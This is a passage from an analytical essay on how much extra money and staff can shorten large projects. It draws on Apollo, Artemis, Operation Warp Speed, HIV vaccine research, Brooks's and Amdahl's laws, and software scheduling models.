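A simple model shows where the saving comes from. Suppose each of three stages has a chance p of working on each flight until it first succeeds, and always works after that. Suppose also that a failure destroys the rocket before the later stages can fire. Both methods then have an expected 3(1 − p)/p failures. Stage-by-stage testing also needs three successful flights, while all-up testing needs only one, so all-up testing saves two flights whatever the value of p. If p is 0.9, all-up testing takes 1.3 flights on average instead of 3.3.

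All-up testing puts more hardware at risk on each flight. In this model it uses 9/p − 6 live stages on average, against 6/p for the cautious method. At p = 0.9 that is 4 stages instead of 6.7, but at p = 0.3 it is 24 instead of 20. All-up testing is therefore faster and uses fewer stages if each stage is more likely than not to work, and NASA improved those odds by testing engines and stages on the ground. The model leaves out how hard it is to find the cause of a failure when many parts are new, which worried von Braun's engineers. Von Braun recalled in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* (1975) that they had learned to make only one major change between flights, and that Mueller's idea struck them as unrealistic.

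The first Saturn V flew successfully on November 9, 1967. NASA made only one more flight without a crew before putting astronauts on the third. An editor's note to Mueller's *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963), the memo that announced the change, estimates that it saved several months or more. The landing came about two years before the 1971 date Mueller had forecast, although other changes contributed to that.

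### What another year would have cost

In 1962 Kennedy asked whether NASA could land on the Moon sooner, and James Webb, its administrator, replied by letter (NASA, 1962). The existing plan aimed for late 1967. Webb called it a vigorous effort but not a crash program, and gave any such target date no better than even odds. He wrote that an extra $427 million right away might bring the landing forward by six months. Gaining a full year would take about $900 million more in fiscal year 1963 and $800 million more the next year. Contractors would have to work long overtime and extra shifts and develop alternative versions of many components, and the schedule would leave no room for a serious test failure.

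David Bell, the president's budget director, estimated Apollo's yearly costs in a *Memorandum for the President* (1962). Over fiscal years 1963 to 1967, they total $15.1 billion for a landing in either mid-1967 or late 1967, and $16.9 billion for one in late 1966. Paying 12% more to finish in four years instead of five implies an effort exponent of about 0.66. The real figure might be a little higher, because the totals leave out the slower plan's spending after June 1967.

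Bell and NASA did not trust the estimate for a crash program enough to recommend one. Bell wrote that a crash program would create enormous management problems without enough assurance of an earlier landing. Webb also worried that contractors with more engineers than they needed, such as McDonnell and Boeing, would use a crash order to push extra staff on him. Brainerd Holmes, Mueller's predecessor, wanted the extra $400 million or so, but Kennedy did not override Webb.

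Webb was probably right. NASA's *Background and Analysis*, a later commentary on the dispute, judges it unlikely that more money at any time would have brought the landing forward, because the schedule depended on the lunar module. No module capable of landing was ready until the summer of 1969, and technical problems rather than a shortage of people held up its designers. On that view, the exponent on further money was close to zero by late 1962, whatever the first surge had achieved. Choosing the route earlier might have helped more. Houbolt first pressed his case to NASA's leadership in May 1961, but Grumman did not win the lander contract until November 1962, a year after North American won the contract for the main spacecraft.

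### The fire

The first crewed flight had already slipped from 1965 to early 1967 when fire broke out in the Apollo 1 cabin in January 1967, during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. The cabin held pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time.

NASA estimates that the fire delayed the overall schedule by more than a year. Before the fire it had expected to land in late 1968, so the landing came less than a year late. According to NASA, a November 1967 plan pointed to a landing in late 1969, but early successes allowed managers to drop some test flights. Work on the Saturn V also continued while engineers rebuilt the cabin. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, since the lander was not ready until the summer of 1969.

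It is hard to say how much haste contributed to the deaths. Harold Finger, a former NASA official, writes in his foreword to Seamans's book that the investigation identified ready solutions. If so, the fixes needed no new knowledge, and a less hurried review of the cabin might have found them beforehand. But a slower program could have made the same mistake, since NASA had also used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft.

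### Two other attempts

According to NASA's commentary, the Soviet Union had not committed to a moon landing by late 1962. It did so only in August 1964, three years after Kennedy. Even then it split the work between rival design bureaus. Sergei Korolev's bureau was to land a man using a giant rocket, the N1, while Vladimir Chelomei's was to send a crew around the moon using a different rocket and spacecraft. Korolev had also fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, and had to use 30 smaller engines in the N1's first stage.

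The Soviets also tested the N1 all-up, but had no stand for firing the complete first stage on the ground. All four launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed while that stage was burning, and each failure destroyed the upper stages before they could be tested. The leadership dropped the project in 1974. The N1 had less money than the Saturn V, a later start, a divided industry and weaker ground testing, so we can't tell from its failure how much each of these mattered.

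Artemis, NASA's current program to return astronauts to the moon, comes closer to a test of slow spending. It began with a 2017 presidential directive, and in 2019 NASA was aiming for a landing in 2024. Dreier estimates that spending has averaged about $6 billion a year since 2017, compared with Apollo's peak of $42 billion in comparable dollars. Artemis's average is about 0.02% of today's GDP, a twentieth of Apollo's share at its peak.

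In February 2026 NASA changed Artemis III from the program's first Moon landing to a docking test in Earth orbit. NASA aims to fly the test in mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). NASA (2026) confirmed in October that Artemis IV should land in 2028. SpaceX and Blue Origin are each building a lander, and NASA will not choose between them until tests show a clear winner, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Outside experts doubt the date, according to Geo.tv's *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026). China is aiming for a landing in 2030.

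If NASA lands in 2028, Artemis will have taken about eleven years from 2017 and $105 billion in 2025 dollars, against eight years and $290 billion for Apollo. Apollo's spending per year was therefore about 3.7 times as large, which gives an effort exponent of a little over 0.2. However, counting from 2017 leaves out earlier work on Artemis, because NASA had been paying for its crew capsule, Orion, since about 2008 and for its rocket since soon afterward. Counting from 2008 and including that earlier spending gives twenty years and an exponent of roughly 0.5.

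Like the figure for Britain's bomb, both figures would be lower bounds if borrowed knowledge made the later task easier, but it isn't clear that it did. NASA now wants a lasting base on the moon, and its moon program inherited hardware from earlier plans to visit asteroids and Mars.

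## Overlapping stages and paying before the results are in: Operation Warp Speed

Apollo's managers saved flights by testing every stage of a new rocket at once. A sponsor can apply the same idea to a whole project by overlapping its stages, starting each one before the previous one has produced results. If the earlier stage then fails, the sponsor loses whatever it has already spent on the later one. Operation Warp Speed risked billions of dollars on COVID-19 vaccines in this way.

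### What overlapping saves and costs

Suppose a project has three stages of two years each, which cost $10 million, $20 million and $100 million. The sponsor spends the money evenly over each stage and stops all work as soon as one fails. Done one after another, the stages take six years. They take four years if each later stage begins a year before the previous one ends, and two if all three begin together. The table gives the expected cost of each schedule.

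| Chance that a stage succeeds | In order (6 years) | Overlapping by a year (4 years) | All at once (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $45 million | $63 million | $130 million |
| 77% for the first, 58% for the second | $70 million | $88 million | $130 million |
| 90% | $109 million | $115 million | $130 million |

The middle row uses the record of vaccines against infectious diseases between 2000 and 2015. According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, 76.8% of candidates moved from the first phase of human trials to the second, and 58.2% from the second to the third. At those rates, finishing in four years instead of six costs 26% more, which implies an effort exponent λ of 0.64. The exponent is 0.55 if each stage has an even chance of success and 0.89 if each has a 90% chance. Finishing sooner therefore adds little cost when a sponsor has good reason to expect the early stages to work.

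The two-year schedule is usually impossible because the later stages depend on results from the earlier ones. For example, nobody should inject 30,000 people with a new vaccine before a few dozen have taken it safely.

### Eleven months instead of ten years

Vaccines normally take 10 to 15 years to develop, according to *COVID-19 vaccines*, and the previous fastest, for mumps, took four. Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020, and Americans received the first authorized doses 338 days later, on December 14. The government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, four months after the sequence was shared.

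Companies normally run the stages in order partly to limit their losses, since the later stages cost the most and each one helps show whether the next is worth starting. Two companies explained this for *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Moncef Slaoui, the drug-industry veteran who led the program's science, compared his task to driving a racecar within its safety limits. His team had worked out which parts of the process it could speed up and which it shouldn't, according to Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*.

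| Step | Normal practice | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 18 to 30 months | Moderna's first human dose came 63 days after it fixed its design | Shortened, and partly overlapped with human trials |
| Phase 1 (safety) and phase 2 (dose and early signs of effect) | Mostly one after the other | Companies combined them or ran them alongside phase 3 | Overlapped |
| Review of phase 2 data | Six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company | Shortened |
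| Counting infections in phase 3 | Until enough volunteers have fallen ill | The same | Could not be skipped |
| Safety follow-up | At least six months for a full license | A median of two months for emergency authorization | Shortened, but not below two months |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | During the trials | Overlapped |

All six companies in the program collected safety and antibody data from a small group before they started large trials, as they would have in normal times. But GAO found that every company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing phase 1. At least half had not finished certain animal studies before their first human trials. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type. One company already had more than ten animal toxicology studies of its technology and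 saw no need for another.

Another company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose. It accepted that each injection might contain more vaccine than people needed, which would mean fewer doses when factories could not make enough for everyone.

The wait for infections is harder to shorten. Half the volunteers in a phase 3 trial get the vaccine and half get a placebo. A monitoring board compares the number of infections in the two groups at set points (*Covid-19 Vaccine Trials*, 2022). If the groups are the same size, efficacy is 1 minus the ratio of infections in the vaccinated group to infections in the placebo group. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, wanted an efficacy of at least 50%.

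Suppose a trial has 30,000 volunteers, the board needs 150 infections, and 0.5% of unprotected people fall ill each month. If the vaccine is 95% effective, the two groups will have about 79 infections a month, and the board will wait just under two months. If the disease were ten times rarer, it would wait 19 months. Doubling the number of volunteers halves the wait, so money helps, but more scientists don't. The Warp Speed trials were planned for between 30,000 and 60,000 people each, at sites where the virus was spreading, and they finished quickly partly because infections were so common.

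Money could not shorten the safety follow-up. The first two vaccines each needed two doses, three or four weeks apart, and the FDA then wanted about two months of observation. About three months passed between a typical volunteer's first injection and the FDA's decision, more than a quarter of the eleven-month total. The FDA could accept two months of observation because most adverse events appear within six weeks of vaccination.

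### Buying doses that might be thrown away

The program's leaders first planned to back two candidates on each of four platforms, according to gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, which quotes Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn. A platform is a method of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new disease by changing the gene or protein the vaccine delivers. By January 2021 the government had announced support for six candidates on three platforms. The sums below are the health department's figures, as listed in *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials*.

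| Company | Platform | Federal money | Status in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | Messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs cells to make a viral protein | $2.48 billion | Authorized in December |
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorized in December |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | A harmless virus that carries the gene for the protein | $1.46 billion | In phase 3 |
| AstraZeneca | A harmless virus that carries the gene | $1.2 billion | In phase 3 |
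| Novavax | The protein itself, with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response | $1.67 billion | In phase 3 |
| Sanofi, with GSK | The protein itself, with a similar ingredient | $2.1 billion | Not yet in phase 3 |

These sums total $10.9 billion. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* gives a figure of more than $18 billion for development and advance purchases.

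About a third of vaccine candidates that enter human trials reach the public. If each of the six had that chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 91%. But all six trained the immune system on the same target, the spike protein that the virus uses to enter cells. If that had been the wrong target, they would probably all have failed together. Using different platforms mainly protected the program against safety problems, manufacturing problems and delays.

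Operation Warp Speed funded Moderna's research and bought its doses, but it only ordered doses from Pfizer and did not fund its trials. Both companies' mRNA vaccines showed about 95% efficacy and received authorization in the same month. Pfizer was large enough that it evidently didn't need federal research money, though it still benefited from the government's promise to buy its doses. Moderna, a much smaller firm that had never brought a vaccine to market, may well have needed the research money.

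Much of the spending went on doses that companies might have had to throw away, according to an article about Slaoui on 1619 Education. Buying doses early can be worthwhile even if the vaccine will probably fail. Suppose a sponsor spends $2 billion on doses before the results, and this brings vaccination forward by three months if the vaccine works. At a one-in-three chance of success, the purchase pays for itself if each month of delay costs more than $1.3 billion. At 85%, the historical success rate for vaccines that reach phase 3, the threshold falls to about $115 million a month. *A Window of Opportunity* cites an estimate of $16 trillion for the pandemic's total impact, so both thresholds were low.

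Early manufacturing nevertheless produced far less than the program's leaders had promised. In May 2020 Slaoui predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of the year, which BioCentury judged too optimistic by a factor of ten. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million. Most of the suitable factories were already busy before the pandemic, and few plants could fill vials under sterile conditions. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. As with steel for the Manhattan Project, the government had to put vaccine makers ahead of other customers, which it did through priority ratings on 18 supply contracts.

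### What was ready before the money came

Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, fixed the design of their vaccine two days after the sequence appeared, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. They could move this fast because earlier research had solved the hard part. The spike protein changes shape easily, and exposure to the wrong shape produces weaker antibodies. By 2013, work on the respiratory virus RSV had shown that a stabilized protein gives a better immune response. By 2017, researchers studying other coronaviruses had found two small changes that hold the spike in the right shape. In January 2020, designers made the same two changes to the new virus's spike.

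No regulator had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine, but developers already knew how to wrap mRNA in tiny fat particles that carry it into cells. Janssen had used its platform for an Ebola vaccine. Officials conceived the network that ran several of the phase 3 trials only in April 2020, and it grew quickly by drawing on existing resources, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*.

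This makes it hard to say how much time the surge itself saved. Conventional development can cost up to $500 million, or $50 million a year over ten years. Moderna received about 54 times as much per year and finished in eleven months, which implies an effort exponent of 0.60. If the earlier research had left only as much work as the mumps vaccine took, four years at a normal pace, and the cost were still $500 million, the exponent would be 0.48. Counting the payment to Moderna for doses as development effort makes both figures too low, but if even less work remained, they are too high.

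*What Drives Innovation?* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2022) argues against the idea that COVID-19 was simply an easy problem. Decades of work had produced no vaccine or effective treatment for the other known human coronaviruses, and almost no expert expected a licensed COVID-19 vaccine before mid-2021. The lack of earlier vaccines is weak evidence of difficulty, though, because SARS disappeared before anyone could have run a large trial. The forecasts are better evidence, and they suggest that few people knew how ready the technology was.

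### How far research followed money and urgency

Agarwal and Gaule also compared the number of COVID-19 trials with the number expected from the size of the market. They counted new clinical trials for 75 diseases and estimated each disease's market from the deaths it causes, giving more weight to deaths in richer countries. A 1% larger market went with about 0.43% more trials, so a market twice as large would have only about a third more. On that basis they expected about 150 COVID-19 trials in 2020, but researchers started 1,433. Under other assumptions about the death toll and how strongly trials increase with market size, the actual number was 4 to 26 times the expected number.

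COVID-19 trials displaced few trials for other diseases. The total number of new trials was 38% higher in 2020 than in 2019. New trials for other diseases fell by around 10% in the middle of 2020 but had recovered by the last quarter, and Agarwal and Gaule put the drop for the whole year at less than 2%. Public bodies such as universities and hospitals ran about 70% of the COVID-19 trials, often with no prospect of profit, so urgency and the wish to help probably mattered as well as money.

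Trial counts measure effort rather than results. Many COVID-19 trials tested existing drugs, which is quicker than developing new ones, and Agarwal and Gaule did not assess the quality of the other trials. There are also untried ideas for tackling a new disease.

Their evidence on speed is weaker. They followed 222 vaccine candidates and found that American and Chinese ones entered preclinical testing about two months sooner than those from other countries. They tentatively credit this lead to early government support such as Operation Warp Speed. But Moderna's candidate was already in human trials two months before the program existed, and the Chinese candidates had a similar lead without it.

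### The HIV vaccine

Some of the knowledge behind the COVID-19 vaccines came from the search for an HIV vaccine, which has gone on far longer and received a great deal of money. According to *A Window of Opportunity*, NIH spent about 16% of its $39 billion budget on infectious diseases in 2019, and nearly half of that 16% went to HIV. That is about $3 billion in one year, though it paid for research on treatment as well as vaccines.

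| Trial | Outcome |
|---|---|
| STEP | Halted in 2007, after signs that the vaccine raised the risk of infection in some men |
| RV144, in Thailand | 31% efficacy after three and a half years, reported in 2009; too weak to bring to market |
| HVTN 702 (Uhambo), in South Africa | Stopped in 2020 with no sign of efficacy |
| Imbokodo | Stopped in 2021 for lack of effect |
| Mosaico | Stopped in 2023 for lack of effect |

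HVTN 702 alone enrolled 5,407 people, ran for more than three years and cost $104 million, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Failed HIV vaccine study is ‘another frustrating defeat’* (2020). It tested a modified version of the Thai vaccine, and it took eleven years to learn that the modest success of 2009 would not carry over. Overlapping the stages would have saved some of that time, but because these vaccines failed in efficacy trials, factories that started early would have made unusable doses.

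HIV is shielded by a coat of sugar molecules that human cells also carry, mutates extremely fast, and changes shape when it infects a cell, according to Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy*. The immune system tends to attack the most conspicuous parts of the virus, which differ from one strain to the next, so its antibodies stop few strains. A stronger response doesn't solve this, since HVTN 702's vaccine produced a stronger overall response than the Thai one but did not protect anyone. Genoveffa Franchini of the US National Cancer Institute blames an added ingredient that provoked a broad reaction instead of the specific one associated with protection in Thailand, according to aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026).

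Some people with HIV develop broadly neutralizing antibodies, which stop many strains, but usually too late to control their own infection. Researchers have spent years working out how to make a healthy immune system produce them. In one approach, germline targeting, the first injection activates the rare immune cells that could eventually make such antibodies, and later injections guide them as they mature. Covid vaccine designers knew in January 2020 which protein to use and which shape it needed, whereas HIV researchers have had to discover the equivalent before a large trial could have much chance of success.

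HIV vaccine researchers made progress in 2026. After 14 years of work, a germline-targeting vaccine produced broadly neutralizing antibodies in about 44% of the macaques that received it, according to Free Press Journal's *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study*. Only one animal reached a level thought to protect against infection. IAVI (2025), a nonprofit that develops HIV vaccines, reports that early human trials had already supported the approach, but nobody has run a large trial of it. RV144 remains the only HIV vaccine efficacy trial with a significant positive result.

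Nobody knows whether a surge on the scale of Operation Warp Speed would speed up the development of an HIV vaccine, because no government has tried one. The US government has recently been cutting funding for HIV vaccine research instead. In 2025 the US Agency for International Development ended its support for HIV vaccine research consortia. NIH officials also told Dennis Burton, an immunologist at Scripps Research, that in the following year they would end the program supporting his consortium's vaccine work, according to WBHM's *A promising new HIV vaccine was set to start trials*.

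## Why adding people stops helping: Brooks's law and work that must be done in order

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed saved time partly by funding rival approaches or by starting later stages early. A sponsor can also put more people on the same work. Software managers often do this when a project is late, and engineers have argued for fifty years about whether it helps.

In 1964, Frederick Brooks became manager of OS/360, the operating system for a new line of IBM computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. Brooks drew on the experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where he stated what people now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted that he was oversimplifying outrageously.

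### What a bigger team costs

Brooks argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task and never need to talk to one another, as when they reap wheat.

In software, newcomers must first learn the technology, the goals and the plan, and only people already on the project can teach them. The effort this takes grows in proportion to the number of newcomers and can be very large. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995), Brooks recalled perhaps half a dozen attempts to move a project from one laboratory to another. Each time the new team in effect started over, even with good documentation and some of the original staff.

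People also have to coordinate. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people make 3 pairs, ten make 45 and a hundred make 4,950. Suppose coordination within each pair takes a tenth of one person's time. The team then does the work of n − 0.1 × n(n − 1)/2 people working alone.

| Team size | Pairs | Useful work, in people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 45 | 5.5 |
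| 15 | 105 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 190 | 1.0 |

If coordinating each pair of people takes up a tenth of one person's time, output peaks at ten or eleven people, when coordination takes up about half of everyone's time. After that, each extra person slows the team down. The tenth is only an assumption. With a hundredth instead, the peak would come at about 100 people.

Some tasks cannot be divided among workers. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. He thought much of debugging was similar, because programmers must often fix one error before they can find the next. His rule for scheduling a software project allowed a third of the time for planning, a sixth for writing code, a quarter for early tests and a quarter for testing the whole system. If extra programmers could speed up only the coding, even an unlimited number of them would shorten the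 schedule by at most a sixth.

### A late project that gets later

Brooks illustrated the law with a job that should take 12 person-months. Three people are scheduled to finish it in four months, reaching one milestone each month. They reach the first milestone a month late, so after two months they still have nine person-months of work to do. If the manager adds nobody, the job will take five months in total.

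The manager adds two people instead. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so the team completes only two person-months of work and has seven left. Five people can do that in 1.4 months, and the project finishes after 4.4 months. On these figures, training alone does not make the project later than it would have been with three people. Brooks got his result by also counting the extra work caused by dividing the job among five people instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the final tests. If this adds three person-months, the two newcomers save no time. If it adds four, the project finishes after 5.2 months, about a week later than if the manager had added no one.

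We can work out when training alone would cause a delay. Suppose n people have W person-months of work left. The manager hires m more, and k of the original team spend one month training them, during which the newcomers produce nothing. The original team would need W/n months. The larger team needs 1 + (W − n + k)/(n + m). The two are equal when

W/n = 1 + k/m

With one trainer for every two newcomers, hiring saves time only if the original team would have needed more than a month and a half to finish.

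| Situation | With the original three | With newcomers, counting only training | Extra work that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's first case: nine person-months left after month 2, two people added | 5 months | 4.4 months | 3 person-months |
| His second case: every part underestimated, 18 person-months left, six people added | 8 months | 5 months | 27 person-months |
| Near the end: three person-months left after month 4, two people added | 5 months | 5.2 months | None; the project is already later |

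Brooks was sure that hiring would also delay the project in his second case. On these figures, hiring would delay it only if reorganization and extra testing turned 18 person-months of work into 45, which seems unlikely for a team of nine. Brooks's law is most plausible close to the end of a project, when too little work remains for the new people to make up the time spent training them.

Managers, however, are bad at judging how close a project is to completion. McConnell (1999), a writer on software management, cites a survey in his critique *Brooks' Law Repealed?* in which the average business system overran its schedule by 120%. He adds that people on most projects think the work is 90% complete for the last half of the project. A manager who expects to finish in three weeks may have six months left, which would be long enough to train new staff. McConnell also calls Brooks's month of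 training "absurdly conservative", because three people could hardly do enough work in two months to need a month to explain it. He agrees that new staff do harm after some point in every project, but places that point later than Brooks does.

### Amdahl's law

Even if newcomers needed no training or coordination, some of the work would still have to happen in order. In 1967 the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl raised this problem for computers with many processors in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping", which moved data around and apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought that engineers might halve this share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times faster.

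The formula now known as Amdahl's law generalizes this. If a share s of the work is serial and n workers divide the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s. With s = 0.3, it cannot exceed 3.3, whatever the budget. The table applies the formula to a project that would take one worker ten years. A "worker" here can also be a standard unit of effort, such as the team's normal budget.

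| Workers | Speed-up | Time | Effort exponent λ, from one worker to this number | λ for the next small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | – | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 6.5 years | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 4.8 years | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 3.7 years | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 3.26 | 3.1 years | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| No limit | 3.33 | 3 years | – | 0 |

The last column, (1 − s)/(sn + 1 − s), is the share of the current schedule spent on divisible work. With one worker, 70% of the time is spent on work that others could share, so 1% more effort brings 0.7% more speed. With 100 workers, divisible work takes only 2% of the time, so hiring more people can hardly shorten the schedule.

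For a project with serial steps, therefore, no single λ holds at every level of effort. Someone who measured λ from a doubling of effort would get 0.62 and predict that a hundredfold increase would make the project 17 times faster, but it would be only 3.3 times faster. Coordination can also push λ below zero, as in the twenty-person team above.

Computer scientists later objected that Amdahl's law assumes a problem of fixed size. People with bigger computers usually tackle bigger problems, in which the serial part is often a smaller share. This is a good argument for large computers, but it only partly supports crash programs, because their sponsors want the same goal sooner. It does suggest that very large goals may have smaller serial shares than small ones.

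Brooks imagined ten excellent programmers writing OS/360, each seven times as productive as an average one, with another sevenfold gain because a small team communicates less. He estimated that they would need ten years, by which time the system might be obsolete. Without the gain from talent, they would need about 71 years, compared with roughly four for the actual project, which averaged about 1,250 people. This implies a λ of 0.60 over a 125-fold increase in staff. Brooks offered the sevenfold communication gain as an upper limit, so on his assumptions λ was at least that high. The numbers are guesses, but they show that he did not think small teams were the fastest way to build large systems.

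### Formulas for compressing a schedule

Engineers who estimate software costs have fitted equations to data from past projects. Gaffney, Valerdi and Ross (2009), in *Approaches to Calculating Systems Engineering Schedule in Parametric Cost Models*, use this one:

size = A × W^p × T^q

W is the total work in person-months, T is the schedule and A is a constant that reflects the team's productivity. SLIM, an estimating tool based on Lawrence Putnam's work, uses an equation of the same form. W is the average number of people E multiplied by T, so T equals a constant divided by E^(p/(p + q)). The effort exponent λ is therefore p/(p + q), and the time-cost elasticity is q/p.

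| Model | p | q | λ | Extra total work to finish 25% sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's original equation | 1/3 | 4/3 | 0.20 | 216% |
| Gaffney and colleagues, first example | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 29% |
| Gaffney and colleagues, second example | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 2% |
| COCOMO II, which uses a multiplier | – | – | 0.45 | 43% |

COCOMO II, a widely used cost model that grew out of the work of the engineer Barry Boehm, takes the normal schedule to be proportional to total work raised to a power of about 0.3. A job with eight times as much work therefore takes roughly twice as long. That equation compares jobs of different sizes. To estimate the effect of putting more people on one job, the model multiplies total work by 1.43 when the manager wants to finish in 75% of the normal time.

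The four exponents run from 0.20 to 0.92, so there is no single λ for software. In a third example from Gaffney and colleagues, longer projects also took more total work. This is more likely because troubled projects ran over on both time and cost than because doubling the staff more than doubles the speed, as a literal reading would imply. Gaffney and colleagues warn that correlation is not causation but do not address the problem, so the other fitted exponents could be wrong for the same reason.

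### The 25% limit

An essay in Communications of the ACM (2019) argues that extra people can shorten a software project by at most 25% from its nominal schedule, meaning the schedule that a good estimate shows to be best. Its evidence is McConnell's 2006 survey of published studies and cost models, which disagree about the cost of saving time but all put the greatest possible saving at 25% or less. The essay dismisses Brooks's law as a description of bad management and says that competent managers can usefully add people up to this limit.

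Amdahl's law may explain the limit. Suppose that 30% of a job must be done in order and that the normal plan uses seven people. That part takes 0.3 of the time one person would need for the whole job, and the rest, divided among seven people, takes 0.7/7 = 0.1. The part that must be done in order then takes up three-quarters of the schedule, so adding people could shorten the schedule by at most a quarter.

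Some estimators base the limit on the most hurried projects in their own data. Gaffney and colleagues calculate "management stress", which rises as a project packs more work into less time, and treat the highest value in their records as the extreme. They concede that this assumes any future project could match the record, and they suggest a more cautious limit for practical use. Such a limit reflects what teams have managed so far, and teams with better tools might well exceed it.

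The 25% figure also isn't a limit on crash programs in general. The first COVID-19 vaccines beat the previous record for development time by far more than 25%, partly because vaccine makers normally run their trials one after another, so extra funding can save a lot of time by letting them overlap trials. A well-planned software project already does much of its work in parallel, so it has less time to save this way.

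### Tests of the law

Abdel-Hamid (1989), in *The dynamics of software project staffing*, built a computer model of software development and used it to simulate the staffing of an actual project and test how far people and months were interchangeable there. In related work with Stuart Madnick, he concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it later. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because training always takes up paid time but delays the project only if too little work remains. Brooks cited their work in 1995 but still called his law the best rough approximation to the truth.

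Another simulation study, Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, found that the rates at which people left, joined and became productive could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. A manager who hires quickly but loses experienced staff may therefore gain little.

Caulfield, Kohli and Maj (2004), in *Sociology in Software Engineering*, simulated eight developers on a job of 90 person-months. The job should take about a year, but in the simulation it takes two because people leave and some work needs redoing. In month eight the manager decides to hire four more developers, who arrive in month ten, work at half capacity for two months and reach full productivity after six. The project finishes only slightly sooner, and doubling the workforce saves just one more month.

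This result is hard to interpret. By a rough calculation that ignores the extra coordination, adding four developers with fourteen months to go should have saved about four months. Caulfield and colleagues suspect a constraint but do not identify it. The simulation supports their advice to staff projects properly from the start, but it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

QSM, the consulting firm Putnam founded, compared projects in its own database. Large teams did not take notably longer than average. On small projects they delivered in the industry-average time or less, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. They cost three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines and almost eight times the average for one of a million, and their software had more defects.

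The results for large systems imply a λ of about zero, but they may understate how much extra people help, because managers don't choose team sizes at random. They may assign more people to harder projects or to ones already in trouble, and QSM suspects that some of its big teams arose this way. In that case, a smaller team might have finished even later. In *The Laws of Software Staffing* (2013), QSM's Donald Beckett attributes most late projects to unreasonable deadlines, vague requirements or poor control of changes, which adding staff doesn't fix.

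### Ways around the law

Hiring early offsets much of the time lost to training, because newcomers have longer to contribute. The team also has less finished work to divide again. But people hired too early may have little to do. According to McConnell, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory recommended starting with a few senior people and adding staff once the requirements and the overall design were mostly complete. Early hiring doesn't reduce the share of the work that must be done in order.

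Modular design reduces the need for coordination. If a hundred people all deal with one another, there are 4,950 pairs. If they work in ten teams of ten, and each team deals with the others through one person, there are 450 pairs within the teams and 45 between them, for a total of 495. On OS/360 Brooks did the opposite, giving every programmer a copy of the whole project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas taught that programmers work better if they see only the interfaces of one another's modules. Brooks called this a "recipe for disaster" in 1975, but twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right.

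Some of the work must still be done in order, however. Someone has to settle the interfaces before the teams can start, as NASA had to before it could divide Apollo among its contractors, and the team cannot test the whole system until the parts are ready. This is true whether the extra workers are people or AI coding agents.

Brooks's law seems to apply less to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and change. The Jargon File's *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, endorses the law but says that open source complicates it. The programmer Eric Raymond suggested that the law breaks down completely in large distributed projects such as the Linux operating system. Volunteers mostly train themselves, so their learning takes little of the core developers' time. Many of them work on small, separate pieces and don't need to talk to one another. Different people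 can also look for different bugs at once, which makes debugging less sequential than Brooks thought. A much smaller group still has to review the changes and fit them together. Linux also has no finishing date, so its growth doesn't show how much sooner a larger team would reach a fixed goal.

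## When money grows faster than the supply of scientists: the NIH budget doubling

A late software project can usually hire more programmers, but a government that rapidly increases funding for a whole field of science may need scientists who haven't finished training yet. The United States ran into this problem when it doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1998 and 2003. About four-fifths of NIH's money goes to universities, hospitals and other outside institutions, so the increase reached laboratories all over the country. The doubling wasn't quite a crash program, because its goal was a larger budget rather than a specific discovery by a set date.

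### Five years up, twelve years flat

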